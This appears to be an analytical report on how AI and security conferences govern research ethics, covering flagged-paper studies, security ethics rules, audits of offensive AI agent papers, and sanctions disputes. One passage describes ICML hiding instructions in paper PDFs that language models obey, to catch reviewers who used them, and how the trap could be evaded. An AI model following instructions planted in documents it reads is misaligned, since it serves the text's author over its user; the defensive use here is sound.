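The people who ran ethics review at NeurIPS never claimed to be trying to stop much research. Bengio and colleagues called the reviews "educational, not prohibitive" and said they did not want to police submissions. Luccioni and colleagues preferred establishing norms to penalising authors for technically important work. They had practical reasons, since laws and ethical standards differ between countries and some authors have no review board to consult.

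There is some evidence that the teaching worked. In 2021, some authors told the organisers that the feedback had helped them improve their papers. Authors replied to only 31% of the 452 ethics reviews, but many of the others had presumably lost interest because their papers were headed for rejection anyway. Luccioni and colleagues also reported that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had set up internal reviews of research projects and cited the NeurIPS process as one reason. If NeurIPS did prompt those reviews, this may be its most valuable result, because an employer or a university can stop a project before it starts. However, Luccioni and colleagues were in charge of the NeurIPS process themselves, and they did not describe how much it had influenced each institution.

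Rejecting only one paper in 9,122 does not by itself prove that ethics review cannot govern people who do not want to learn. Few drivers lose their licences, and most still stop at red lights. Conditional acceptance worked well where the organisers of NeurIPS and ICLR used it, because authors badly wanted a place and could get one by fixing the problem.

Several features of the process support the objection more strongly than the rejection rate does. Authors cannot predict which papers will be flagged, and the reliability figures suggest that this is largely luck. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews of accepted papers. This protects people from unfair suspicion, but it also hides decisions that would show other researchers where the limits are. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledged that publishing the reviews had a clear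 educational benefit, but worried that it might also attract unhelpful public comment.

The remedies also suit some harms much better than others. Removing a stolen dataset from a paper deals with much of the problem, but adding a paragraph about risks changes very little when the danger is that the method works. The only complete remedy a conference has in that case is to refuse the paper, and organisers have kept that for extreme cases.

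Other critics think that even this process goes too far, because reviewers should judge the science and leave its consequences to others. In the online discussion of the 2020 rule, one commenter called the requirement "wokeness gone wild". Another, who was broadly in favour, pointed out that machine learning researchers aren't trained to analyse effects on society. Prunkl and colleagues shared the concern about expertise and warned that shallow statements could trivialise ethics or give readers a false sense of security. They described an experiment in which nanoscientists applying for British grants had to list the risks of their projects. Very few mentioned environmental effects, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about relatively minor matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they had felt "out of their depth".

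NeurIPS concedes in its 2023 guidelines that most papers present general-purpose methods, and that real-world effects often come from the combined progress of many papers, which makes it hard to hold any one paper responsible. Rappert found the same difficulty in biology.

This is a good reason not to ask reviewers to forecast the social effects of every new algorithm, but a weaker reason to ignore a paper's stated goal. NeurIPS already refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and a reviewer can apply that rule by reading the paper, without predicting who will use it. The organisers could write similar rules about other goals, but these would be hard to sustain unless researchers broadly agreed that the goals were wrong. There is no sign of such agreement about self-improving AI at NeurIPS, which has accepted a workshop in Sydney on autonomous machine learning research.

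## Studies of whether ethics requirements change research

The people who ran ethics review at NeurIPS wanted to educate researchers, so a fair test is whether researchers work differently afterwards. Anyone can read what authors write about ethics, but it is harder to find out whether they chose a safer dataset, asked for consent or dropped a project, and harder still to know whether they would have done so anyway. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on this. The evidence comes from reading authors' statements, following flagged papers to their next venue, and interviewing researchers.

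### What authors wrote about their impact

The oldest studies concern the impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020 and stopped requiring a year later. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. Authors effectively opted out in one paper in ten, sometimes writing only "Not applicable". This was much more common in theory (25%) than in applied work (2%). Authors also used words for "positive" somewhat more often than words for "negative". That measure is crude, since an author who mentions a medical use presumably means it as a benefit, whatever the wording.

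Ashurst and colleagues also cite a survey in which the vast majority of authors said they had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half said less than one. By contrast, the paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had a 4,337-word statement, and some of its authors had worked mainly on that analysis. NeurIPS set no quality standard for the statements, so most authors had little reason to do more than the minimum.

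Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of these statements more closely in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. According to Ashurst and colleagues, 24% of the sample discussed bias, 19% privacy and 10% the environment. Some authors mentioned no harms.

NeurIPS required impact statements in 2020 but only encouraged authors to discuss harms in 2021. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) found that 768 of the papers accepted in 2021, or 33%, included a discussion of social impact. The year before, 90% had included a real statement. The 2020 rule clearly changed what authors wrote, but much of that change disappeared after the requirement ended.

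Liu and colleagues then read 231 randomly chosen statements from 2021. Authors proposed a way to reduce some harm in 26 of them (11%) and had carried one out in 5 (2.2%). One of the five teams was worried about the energy needed to train large models and developed an approximation that used less. Many others left the problem to users of the method, to their subfield, or to future work. This is partly reasonable, because someone who publishes a general method for sorting data into groups can't control who uses it. But it also lets a statement list harms without committing anyone to address them.

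The ethics reviewers also asked for more text. Of the 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers, two thirds recommended adding material and only 6% recommended removing something. About half recommended identifying or discussing an ethical problem further, and about a quarter recommended steps to reduce harm. When reviewers made suggestions, authors who replied were always open to at least some of them. One team promised a small change to the research itself, replacing an image dataset that its creators had withdrawn. The team said it had used the dataset "simply because" an earlier paper had. The ethics reviews of another 215 papers stayed private because NeurIPS rejected the papers, and their authors had less reason to be agreeable.

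Texts like these are poor evidence about research decisions. A scientist who gives up a dangerous project leaves no statement, and one who redesigned a study early on may mention it only briefly. A long and thoughtful statement may accompany a project that nobody altered. Completed mitigation was rare in 2021, which suggests that having to think about harm seldom led authors to change their methods, though they may have made earlier changes that they never mentioned.

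### Flagged papers at their next venue

In September 2026 Nishi and colleagues published the first large attempt to study the research itself. They used ICLR because it publishes all submissions and their reviews, even for rejected papers. Among 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, they found 2,498 with an ethics flag. The yearly number rose from 107 in 2022, the first year with public flags in their data, to 1,100 in 2026.

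Of the flagged ICLR papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. Nishi and colleagues looked for later versions of these. Since authors often change a paper's title, abstract or list of authors, they used a program to rank possible matches by similarity, then read the 601 best candidates and confirmed 446 as resubmissions.

For each one, they found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They counted changes to consent, oversight, data access or release terms as changes of procedure, and changes to data, models, evaluations or experimental design as changes of method. Rewriting only the claims or the discussion of harms and limitations counted as a change of wording.

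| What changed in response to the concern | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

In the last three groups (76 papers, or 17%), authors had taken steps such as removing information that identified people, obtaining consent or a review board's approval, adding safety evaluations, or changing who could access the data.

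To find out why there were so few, Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 cases. Authors often conceded part of a criticism in their rebuttal, then left the concession out of the next version. They probably conceded because reviewers might still raise their scores, and dropped the concession because those reviewers had no say after the paper was rejected. Some authors may also never have been persuaded. In most cases, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. In at least one case, that reviewer had scored the paper higher than the others did, so its authors had little reason to think it was rejected on ethical grounds.

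Nishi and colleagues invited 25 authors to an interview, and three agreed. One described peer review as "mostly to filter out papers". Another had left the methods essentially unchanged and compared review to a coin flip. The third had cut the part that reviewers disliked and done a lot of new research, recruiting 5,000 people for another round of labelling, but still thought of review as "an editorial process". Three volunteers are too few to show how common these attitudes are.

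The study gives good evidence that many flags have no visible effect on the next version of a paper. It gives much weaker evidence about how much ethics review changes research overall, because the 446 papers are only the rejected or withdrawn ones for which Nishi and colleagues found a resubmission. They found none for the other 1,411. Some of those had probably not been resubmitted yet, and the search must have missed some resubmissions, but some authors may have dropped the project because of the flag. If one in ten did, that would be 141 abandoned projects, nearly twice the number of papers with a substantial change. The study also leaves out the flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors had the strongest reason to fix a problem quickly.

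Some flags did not deserve a response. Among flagged papers at NeurIPS 2021 that two ethics reviewers assessed, both saw an ethical issue in only about 39%. If the same share held for ICLR's flags, about 174 of the 446 resubmissions clearly needed attention. In the best case, all 76 changes were made to those papers, and authors dealt with 44% of the clear problems.

But the 17% may include changes unrelated to the flag. Authors revise rejected papers anyway, and safety evaluations may have become more common in the field. Nishi and colleagues didn't compare the flagged papers with similar unflagged ones, so they can't say how many would have changed without a flag. If 10% would have, the flag would account for only 7 percentage points. They also don't report how often their four coders agreed when working separately. Some of these problems make ethics review look less effective than it is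 and others make it look more effective, so its true influence could be higher or lower than 17%.

### How computer security came to require ethics sections

Computer security is a useful comparison because its researchers often do things that could hurt strangers, such as probing live systems or studying stolen data. Its leading conferences are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), ACM's Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) traced these conferences' ethics rules through 99 calls for papers and interviews with 20 researchers.

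In the 2000s, each programme committee could still meet in one room and discuss every submission. Researchers were arguing about leaked personal data and about botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which some wanted to infiltrate and study. These arguments led to the Menlo Report of 2012, a statement of ethical principles for research on information technology. USENIX Security added one sentence about ethics to its call for papers in 2013, and the other three conferences had followed by 2017. But none of the four mentioned the Menlo Report in a call until 2022.

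Two controversies made the subject harder to ignore. One was the 2015 censorship study known as Encore, which used people's browsers without their knowledge. The other began when Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip vulnerabilities into Linux, the open-source operating system. They submitted deliberately flawed changes to its volunteer developers without asking permission. All four reviewers at IEEE S&P liked the resulting paper, and their scores put it in the top 5% of submissions (Corbet 2021, *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper*).

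A group of outside security professionals and academics learned of the acceptance through Twitter and complained to the chairs in a letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, that the study had experimented on human subjects, the developers. In April 2021, Lu (2021) apologised in *An open letter to the Linux community* and admitted that not finding a way to consult the developers first had been a mistake. The authors withdrew the paper, and in May IEEE S&P (2021) announced changes to how it would handle ethics. The reviewers had rated the technical work highly but had missed or underrated a problem that outsiders found obvious.

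IEEE S&P and USENIX Security both set up research ethics committees in 2022, and NDSS now has one too. Nine of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed mentioned the Linux paper as a reason for the greater attention to ethics, although one senior researcher thought it had only sped up a change already under way. Much like the ethics reviewers at NeurIPS, the committees advise on flagged papers and leave the final decision to the programme chairs.

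Conference chairs sometimes accept a paper despite the committee's ethical concerns. USENIX published one such paper, submitted to its 2023 conference, and attached a statement that some of the experiments raised "significant ethical concerns". Researchers disagree about whether conferences should do this. The statement warns others against similar work, but it also suggests that a conference will overlook serious ethical problems if the results are interesting. Readers who find only the preprint may not see the statement.

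USENIX Security went furthest in 2025, when it told authors to discuss the ethics of their work even if they thought the subject did not apply to them, and gave them an extra page to do so. According to Hantke and colleagues, USENIX rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because they had no ethics section. By comparison, NeurIPS organisers rejected one main-track paper in 9,122 on ethical grounds in 2021. The two figures measure different things, since an organiser can spot a missing section in seconds without deciding whether anyone did wrong. But USENIX showed that a leading conference can enforce an unpopular rule on a large scale.

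The requirements for 2026 vary a good deal, as Happe and Cito found in *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2026), which compares six conferences:

| Conference | Titled ethics section | Weighing of benefits and harms | Measures to reduce harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional or encouraged | Conditional or encouraged |
| CCS | Conditional or encouraged | Conditional or encouraged | Conditional or encouraged |
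| NDSS | Conditional or encouraged | Required | Conditional or encouraged |
| IEEE EuroS&P | No rule | Required | No rule |
| ACM AsiaCCS | No rule | No rule | No rule |

All six conferences can reject a paper for failing to meet their ethics requirements, even AsiaCCS, which explains them in only a sentence or two. USENIX asks authors to identify who might be affected, weigh the harms, and either reduce them or list the ones that remain. Authors must also explain why they decided to go ahead.

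### What security researchers say about the rules

More than half of the researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed said ethics sections helped them reflect on their work. One recalled having "thought more about ethics than I did for any other conference" when preparing a paper for USENIX in 2025, and now uses that analysis as a starting point for new papers. If many authors do the same, a requirement that comes too late for one project could still influence the next, which wouldn't show up in a study of a single paper.

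Others did the minimum, including two junior researchers who had copied text from other papers or used a language model to write the section. A programme chair said of the new requirement that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mostly because of the strict rejections. Some authors in fields such as cryptography did not know what to write. Half of the interviewees complained that conferences change their guidelines every year.

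The interviewees largely agreed that conferences need the power to reject papers, because otherwise researchers who want to act unethically have no reason to stop. A senior and a junior researcher dismissed the objection that a rejected paper will appear elsewhere, arguing that publication in a lesser venue counts for little. But another interviewee had seen one of the four leading conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it, so the rejection may only have delayed publication.

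Interviews are better than texts at revealing why people do things, but interviewees may exaggerate how much they reflect, especially to someone studying ethics. Ten of the 20 interviewees were senior researchers, most of whom had chaired a conference or its ethics committee, and the other ten were junior researchers, nearly all doctoral students. Hantke and colleagues point out that researchers who care about ethics were probably more willing to take part, and that the study missed those who had never published at these conferences, some of whom may have avoided them for ethical reasons.

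Their count of words in published papers has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. By 2024, 22% of papers at the four conferences used research ethics vocabulary, which had been largely absent until the late 2000s. This rise came before any of the four required an ethics section, so authors were not just complying with a requirement. Part of the rise may come from growth in research with human participants, where discussing ethics has long been normal.

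### An audit of papers on offensive AI agents

Happe and Cito examined 54 papers, published from 2023 to 2026, that present AI agents able to attack computer systems. Security professionals can use such agents to test a client's defences, but criminals could use them to attack anyone.

Authors acknowledged the possibility of misuse in 31 of the papers (57%), but only 8 papers (15%) reported a concrete measure against it, such as restricting access to the code or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Seven of those 8 were among the 31 that acknowledged misuse. By contrast, 91% of the papers described precautions to keep the agent from doing damage during the experiment. Half of the papers came with public code or reusable instructions for the agent, and only 4 reported withholding or restricting the code for security reasons.

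These authors were much more careful about the risks of doing the research than about the risks of publishing it. One reason may be that a laboratory accident would hurt their own institution, whereas misuse would hurt strangers later. Publishing code also brings citations and lets others check the results.

Happe and Cito's audit could cover only what authors reported, and some of those who released no code may have held it back for safety without saying so. The audit also can't show whether the new conference rules work, because most of the papers are older than the 2026 rules and many never went through a conference that had them. But it provides a baseline. It would be encouraging if a repeat audit in two years found that the share of papers with concrete protections had risen well above 15%.

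Happe and Cito doubt that it will rise much, because authors can meet most of the requirements by describing who might suffer and how. They would ask authors what they have done to prevent misuse and what danger remains. This change is sensible as long as authors may answer "nothing, because any precaution would make the research useless" for work whose benefits justify it, since they will otherwise invent precautions.

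### Carrying flags over to the next venue

Nishi and colleagues' preferred reform is for authors to tell the next conference they submit to, in confidence, about an earlier ethics flag. Authors would name the type of concern and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An ethics reviewer would then reassess the matter.

At NeurIPS in 2021, a second committee flagged only 3 of the 23 papers flagged by the first. At that rate, a concern raised at one venue has about a 24% chance of being raised again at at least one of the next two (1 − 0.87²), so authors who want to ignore it can reasonably expect to succeed.

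The main objection is that knowing about an earlier rejection makes reviewers harsher. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Prior and Prejudice*, tested this with 133 students and recent graduates, each of whom reviewed one of 19 machine learning papers. Reviewers told that their paper was a resubmission scored it 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than those who were not told (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). More experienced reviewers may be less easily swayed, but novices do much of the reviewing at large conferences. Stelmakh and colleagues estimated that about 35% of ICML's reviewers in 2020 were fairly junior and had nominated themselves.

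Nishi and colleagues avoid most of this problem because only the ethics reviewer would know about the earlier flag, not the ordinary reviewers or the area chairs. A harder problem is that authors might not disclose that their paper was flagged before. Anyone can check ICLR's public record, but NeurIPS and ICML release a rejected paper's reviews only if its authors agree, so the conferences would have to compare confidential records. Voluntary disclosure is unlikely to work. In 2020, the programming conference ICFP stopped letting authors attach old reviews because nobody had done so the year before.

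It would also be unfair to pass every flag on to a paper's next venue, because many flags lack substance. Conferences could pass on only the concerns that an ethics reviewer had confirmed. That would protect authors from one reviewer's hasty flag and leave the next venue far fewer cases to examine.

A more ambitious version would have several conferences share one ethics committee. The security researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues liked this idea, rating it 4 out of 5 on average, but doubted it was practical because the conferences have different managers and tight schedules. Some suggested shared rules instead, with each conference judging its own cases.

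### Earlier review and better-matched reviewers

Nishi and colleagues also propose that authors submit a plan for ethics review before they may submit the full paper. In principle this is the most valuable of their reforms, since it could change a study before anyone collects data or runs a risky experiment. It would also take the most work. ICLR had 19,525 submissions in 2026, and reviewing a plan for each would require a second large pool of reviewers, many of whom would read plans for projects that never became papers.

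A voluntary service would be less of a burden, but it would miss the people who need it most. Two senior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that a security conference had once let authors ask for ethical advice in advance, but ended the service because few did. One reason was that people who wrote troublesome papers often didn't realise they had anything to ask about. Some junior researchers still wanted such a service, which suggests that the old one may not have been well known.

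A conference could require early review only for a few kinds of study that authors can recognise without much ethical insight, such as experiments on unwitting people, tests on other people's live systems, or attempts to build an agent that attacks computers. This rule would exempt most papers. The Linux study would have needed early review, provided that its authors accepted that they were experimenting on the developers.

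The last proposal is to match reviewers more closely to a paper's subject, so that authors take their criticism more seriously. ICML already asks anyone who flags a paper what expertise the ethics reviewer should have, according to the form reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). In 2025 USENIX Security paired philosophers with technical members of its ethics committee, and two of the researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed called the arrangement a success. Closer matching is worth doing because it takes little effort. But the evidence that poor matching explains why authors ignore flags comes mostly from the three interviews by Nishi and colleagues, and people whose papers have been rejected often think the reviewer didn't understand them.

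Of the three reforms, carrying over confirmed concerns looks like the best place to start. It targets the stage at which authors were seen to drop their concessions, and it needs no extra reviewers for the great majority of papers.

### An experiment that could establish cause

Conferences could test whether this reform works by introducing it for a randomly chosen half of the eligible papers. Stelmakh and colleagues have already randomised what reviewers knew about a paper, and in 2026 ICML ran a randomised experiment on the use of language models in reviewing.

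ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS could run an experiment on all rejected papers for which an ethics reviewer had confirmed a moderate concern. They would exclude severe cases from the experiment and pursue all of them. For half of the papers, chosen at random, the conferences would pass the concern on to the paper's next venue, and the authors would know this. For the other half, the concern would lapse on rejection, as it does now. After 18 months, coders who did not know which group a paper was in would compare its versions, as Nishi and colleagues did.

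The organisers would need to ask all the authors what happened to their projects, including those who never resubmitted. Coders who looked only at resubmissions would miss authors who had dropped a project because the concern would follow it, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. The coders would also have to count moves to venues outside the scheme separately, because an author who avoids the rule has not changed the research.

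The experiment would need about 330 papers if 17% of authors normally change their methods or procedures and carrying over the concern raises this to 30%. That many papers would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the normal rate for confirmed concerns is closer to 44%, detecting the same 13-point rise would take about 460 papers. ICLR had 1,100 flagged submissions in 2026. Perhaps 300 of those were rejected or withdrawn and would have had a confirmed concern, so three conferences together could probably find enough papers in a year.

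This would test the reform, but not show whether an ordinary flag does any good. To find out, ethics reviewers could read a random sample of unflagged papers. When they found a moderate concern, they would tell the authors at once for half of the papers and some months later for the rest. The delay would be acceptable only where waiting put nobody at risk. Some security researchers already want such random checks because technical reviewers miss problems, so the sample would be useful even without the experiment.

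Neither design would show whether a rule stops people from starting harmful projects, which may be its most important effect. To measure that, a conference would have to announce a requirement for randomly chosen research topics at least a year ahead, then compare what researchers chose to study in topics with and without the requirement. A simpler approach is to repeat Happe and Cito's audit and compare conferences that tightened their rules with those that did not. But security researchers tend to send the same papers to all four leading conferences, so a strict rule at one could change which papers the others receive.

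## What conferences have punished, and the research they cannot reach

Conferences seldom refuse a paper on ethical grounds, but they can punish hundreds of people at once. In March 2026 ICML desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of its submissions, because each had an author who had used language models while reviewing, after agreeing not to. The organisers had not found anything wrong with the papers themselves.

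### How ICML caught its reviewers

ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. For 2026 the organisers surveyed the previous year's reviewers, found them divided, and offered two policies. Reviewers under the conservative policy could not use a language model at any stage. Those under the permissive policy could use one to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and did so for 29% of papers.

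Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML assigned the conservative policy only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said they would accept either one. ICML had warned reviewers that breaking their assigned policy could get their own submissions rejected.

To detect the use of language models, the organisers then drew two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. In the PDF they hid an instruction to include both phrases in the review, which a language model could read but a person could not see. The chance of drawing any given pair is below one in ten billion, so a review that contained both had almost certainly involved a language model. A person checked every suspect review in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only reporting it. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false accusation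 among roughly 53,000 reviews. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids authors to hide instructions to language models in their own papers.

The trap caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 of the reviews. Of those reviewers, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", authors whom ICML required to review because they had submitted papers. ICML rejected the 497 papers for which they were the designated reciprocal reviewers. The other 108 did not hold that role for any active submission, so ICML deleted the offending reviews but rejected no papers. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because they had used a language model in more than half of their reviews. The original announcement wrongly linked all 506 reviewers to the rejected papers, and the organisers corrected it on 26 March.

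Co-authors lost their papers too, though many presumably knew nothing about the reviews. That is harsh, but it gives teams a strong reason to designate a conscientious reviewer.

### How many it missed

Agarwal and colleagues admit that the trap was easy to avoid. Reviewers could have read about it for almost the whole review period, and they could have removed the hidden text or rewritten the model's answer. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. The trap mainly caught reviewers who gave a model the PDF and pasted in its answer unchanged.

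Other evidence suggests that many more reviewers broke the rules:

| Measure | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews caught by the hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who admitted a use that their policy forbade | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Sampled reviews that an AI-text detector classed as human-written, among reviewers assigned at random | 48.2% | 35.4% |

The last row is the best evidence that the ban changed behaviour. ICML randomly assigned a policy to 1,920 reviewers who had said they would accept either, so the two groups should have been alike in other ways. The ban raised the share of apparently human-written reviews by about 13 percentage points, but the detector still classed only about half of the reviews under the ban as human-written. Such detectors often mistake human writing polished by a model for model-written text, but polished reviews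 would also have broken the ban.

By a rough estimate, ICML caught a little under one in five of the reviewers who broke the ban. If reviewers wrote about five reviews each, some 10,500 of them worked under the ban, and the trap caught about 5%. The survey left out people who had been caught, and 22.5% of those who answered admitted a breach. The estimate is shaky because fewer than one reviewer in ten answered the survey.

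ICML rejected about one paper for each reviewer it caught. An offender's expected loss was therefore about a fifth of a submission, or a twentieth of an accepted paper, since ICML accepts roughly one submission in four. That is a small penalty for skipping several days of tedious work. Yet more than three-quarters of the surveyed reviewers under the ban said they had followed it. Many probably did so because they had given their word or agreed with the rule. Reviewers who broke the ban often blamed their workload or were unsure what it allowed.

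The ban made almost no difference to the scores that papers received at ICML. Papers that the organisers randomly moved to the conservative policy averaged 3.31 out of 6, and those left under the permissive policy averaged 3.32. So ICML was enforcing a promise to authors who did not want a model to read their work, and there is little sign that the ban also protected the accuracy of its decisions.

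### Invented references and machine-written papers

For its 2026 conference, ICLR instead let authors and reviewers use language models, but they had to disclose it and were responsible for any falsehood a model introduced. The organisers based both rules on ICLR's code of ethics, which already allowed them to reject work that violated it. In November 2025, ICLR announced that it would desk-reject papers whose authors had used a model extensively without disclosing it. It would act only when an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence, because detection programs make mistakes.

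In practice, ICLR's organisers mostly looked for references to papers that do not exist. A program searched for each reference in several databases and on the web. It often flagged real references, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs and then programme chairs checked what it found, so at least three people looked at each suspect paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed fake reference and let authors appeal. These cases are among its 779 desk rejections, but it did not publish a separate count.

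This was fair to authors because it is easy to prove that a reference was invented. But citing an invented reference is a different offence from hiding the use of a model. An author who let a model write most of the paper without disclosing it had little to fear if they checked the references.

In June 2026 the organisers of a small track at NeurIPS rejected papers on weaker evidence. The track was for position papers, which argue for a view about the field, and authors had to promise that people had written substantially all of the text. The organisers ran the 969 submissions through a commercial AI-text detector and rejected 178 (18.4%), normally without appeal (NeurIPS, 2026). For another 123, they told authors to prove that they had followed the rule, for instance by supplying the document's version history.

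Most of those authors had probably broken the rule. The detector scored each of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT existed, below 50%. On a stricter version of the test, it scored 77 of the rejected submissions at 90% or more. The case against the other 101 was weaker. Of these, 79 scored at least 80%, and the organisers also considered factors such as whether an author had submitted several papers alone or had another paper rejected. Another rejection may make a breach more likely, but it does not show who wrote the paper in question. The remaining 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had declared no use of AI.

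The organisers also tested the detector on ten samples of text with permitted editing, and it made no mistakes. Ten samples are too few to be reassuring, because a detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of such samples would still get all ten right about 6% of the time.

### What made these rules enforceable

Nobody could reasonably misread ICML's rule, at least as it applied to the kind of use it caught. The reviewers had agreed to it, so they could not easily complain that the organisers were imposing their own values. Checking 53,000 reviews for two phrases took very little work. The organisers already held the reviewers' own papers, so they could impose the penalty on their own.

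A rule against dangerous research would have few of these advantages. Suppose ICML banned papers that make AI agents better at avoiding human control. Authors could argue that their method just makes agents more reliable, and many would never have agreed to the ban. No hidden phrase would reveal an experiment's purpose, so an expert would have to read each doubtful paper. ICML could still reject the paper, which might be a serious loss to a doctoral student, but the method would still exist and could already be online.

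Conferences can increase the penalty by sharing offenders' names with other venues. ICML may reject every submission by an offending author. It also keeps a list of people who have broken its ethical standards, which it may give to other conferences or journals that ask. NeurIPS can pass on the names of people who breach its code of ethics, and may also do so when authors and reviewers collude. Sharing names increases the penalty only if other venues ask for them and act on them.

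ICLR's 2026 review showed the limits of its power to punish misconduct. Someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that hosts its reviewing, and leaked the names of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. Reports of threats, harassment and attempts at collusion followed. ICLR reset all review scores to what they were before authors replied to reviewers, and assigned new area chairs to every paper. It banned community members who had taken part and rejected their submissions. But many of the cases involved people outside the community who had no submissions.

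### The sanctions dispute at NeurIPS

A conference also depends on governments, which can limit whom it may serve, and on the institutions that decide how much credit to give its papers. Both affected NeurIPS in March 2026, when it briefly barred authors at sanctioned institutions.

In its handbook of Monday 23 March, NeurIPS counted peer review and publication as "services" it could not provide to sanctioned organisations, as Caixin Global reported, and linked to a search tool run by the US Treasury's sanctions office. The office keeps several lists. The strictest covers "Specially Designated Nationals" (SDNs), many of them drug traffickers or militants, with whom Americans may do almost no business. The tool also searched lists that carry narrower restrictions, so Chinese companies such as Huawei and SenseTime appeared to be barred.

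The China Computer Federation called for a boycott on Wednesday and threatened to drop NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended venues unless the conference promptly corrected the rule, according to Zhan (2026), in *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!*. Many Chinese universities use that catalogue to judge their researchers. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) reports that the Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal to its members.

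On Thursday the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's main federation of scientific societies, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic life. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) described the rule as covering only the SDN list, which NeurIPS soon said was what it had meant. The rule's scope caused considerable confusion, even among people reporting on it.

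The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) went further on Friday. It cut off travel money for the conference and, in its *Statement* (2026), stopped recognising NeurIPS 2026 papers as "representative achievements" when researchers apply for its projects. However, it would still credit a paper's influence if a Chinese society had evaluated the work fairly.

Baptista reports that NeurIPS soon announced it had published the restriction by mistake. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* now bars only SDNs and people who represent or are affiliated with them, and expressly allows submissions from organisations on the other lists.

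NeurIPS (2026) said that the miscommunication with its lawyers had led it to link to the wrong tool. It apologised and said it had never intended to go beyond what the law required. This is believable, because the corrected rule matches the conference's earlier practice and a wrong link is an easy mistake to make. The corrected page also places the sanctions office in the State Department rather than the Treasury, which suggests that nobody was checking the wording closely. NeurIPS thanked the community for pointing out the problem, so the protests probably led to the correction, whether or not the organisers feared the boycott.

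Three weeks after the apology, CAST was still refusing to recognise the papers, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). A Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair said that many of his peers would not submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. He also said that CAST and other national bodies had asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive.

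China had leverage because NeurIPS depends on Chinese researchers. In 2025, Chinese institutions presented more papers there than American institutions did, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. A conference that banned a line of dangerous research would face the same difficulty if a large country's scientific bodies disagreed. Those bodies could tell their researchers that papers at a rival conference would count for just as much.

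NeurIPS has no comparable influence over US sanctions law, though the government has relented before. In 2004, according to The Transmitter, the sanctions office reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. Some researchers want the foundation to leave the United States, but it would then have to obey another country's law. Yasser Roudi, a neuroscientist at King's College London, suggested that NeurIPS should at least tell people whether it had applied for a waiver.

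### What societies can do to their members

Scientific societies such as ACM can expel members, a penalty that conferences lack. IEEE can censure, suspend or expel a member who breaks its code of ethics, and it bars some authors from its publications for offences such as plagiarism.

Neither society appears to have publicly punished anyone because their research was dangerous, though ACM keeps its proceedings confidential, so there may have been private cases. In the best-known disputes in computer security, the pressure came from elsewhere. The committee that considered the 2015 censorship study published it with a warning. The harshest response to the University of Minnesota's Linux experiment came from the Linux developers. In April 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior, announced that they would stop accepting contributions from the university. Like ICML, they could do this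 at once because they controlled something the offenders wanted.

Expulsion would also do less to stop a computer scientist than losing a licence does to stop a doctor. Nobody needs to belong to ACM or IEEE to train a model or work for a company that trains them. An expelled member might lose some colleagues' respect and find it harder to get a university post, but an employer who valued the work could ignore the expulsion. The serious penalties for dangerous biology came from institutions with more power than a scientific society. He Jiankui's university dismissed him and a court sent him to prison, while Martin Cline lost federal grants.

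### Research that never reaches a venue

Much of the most advanced AI research takes place in companies that do not need a conference's approval. Stanford's 2025 AI Index credited companies with nearly 90% of the notable AI models released in 2024, up from 60% a year earlier. Those figures are getting old, but the cost of training the largest models has made it hard for universities to catch up.

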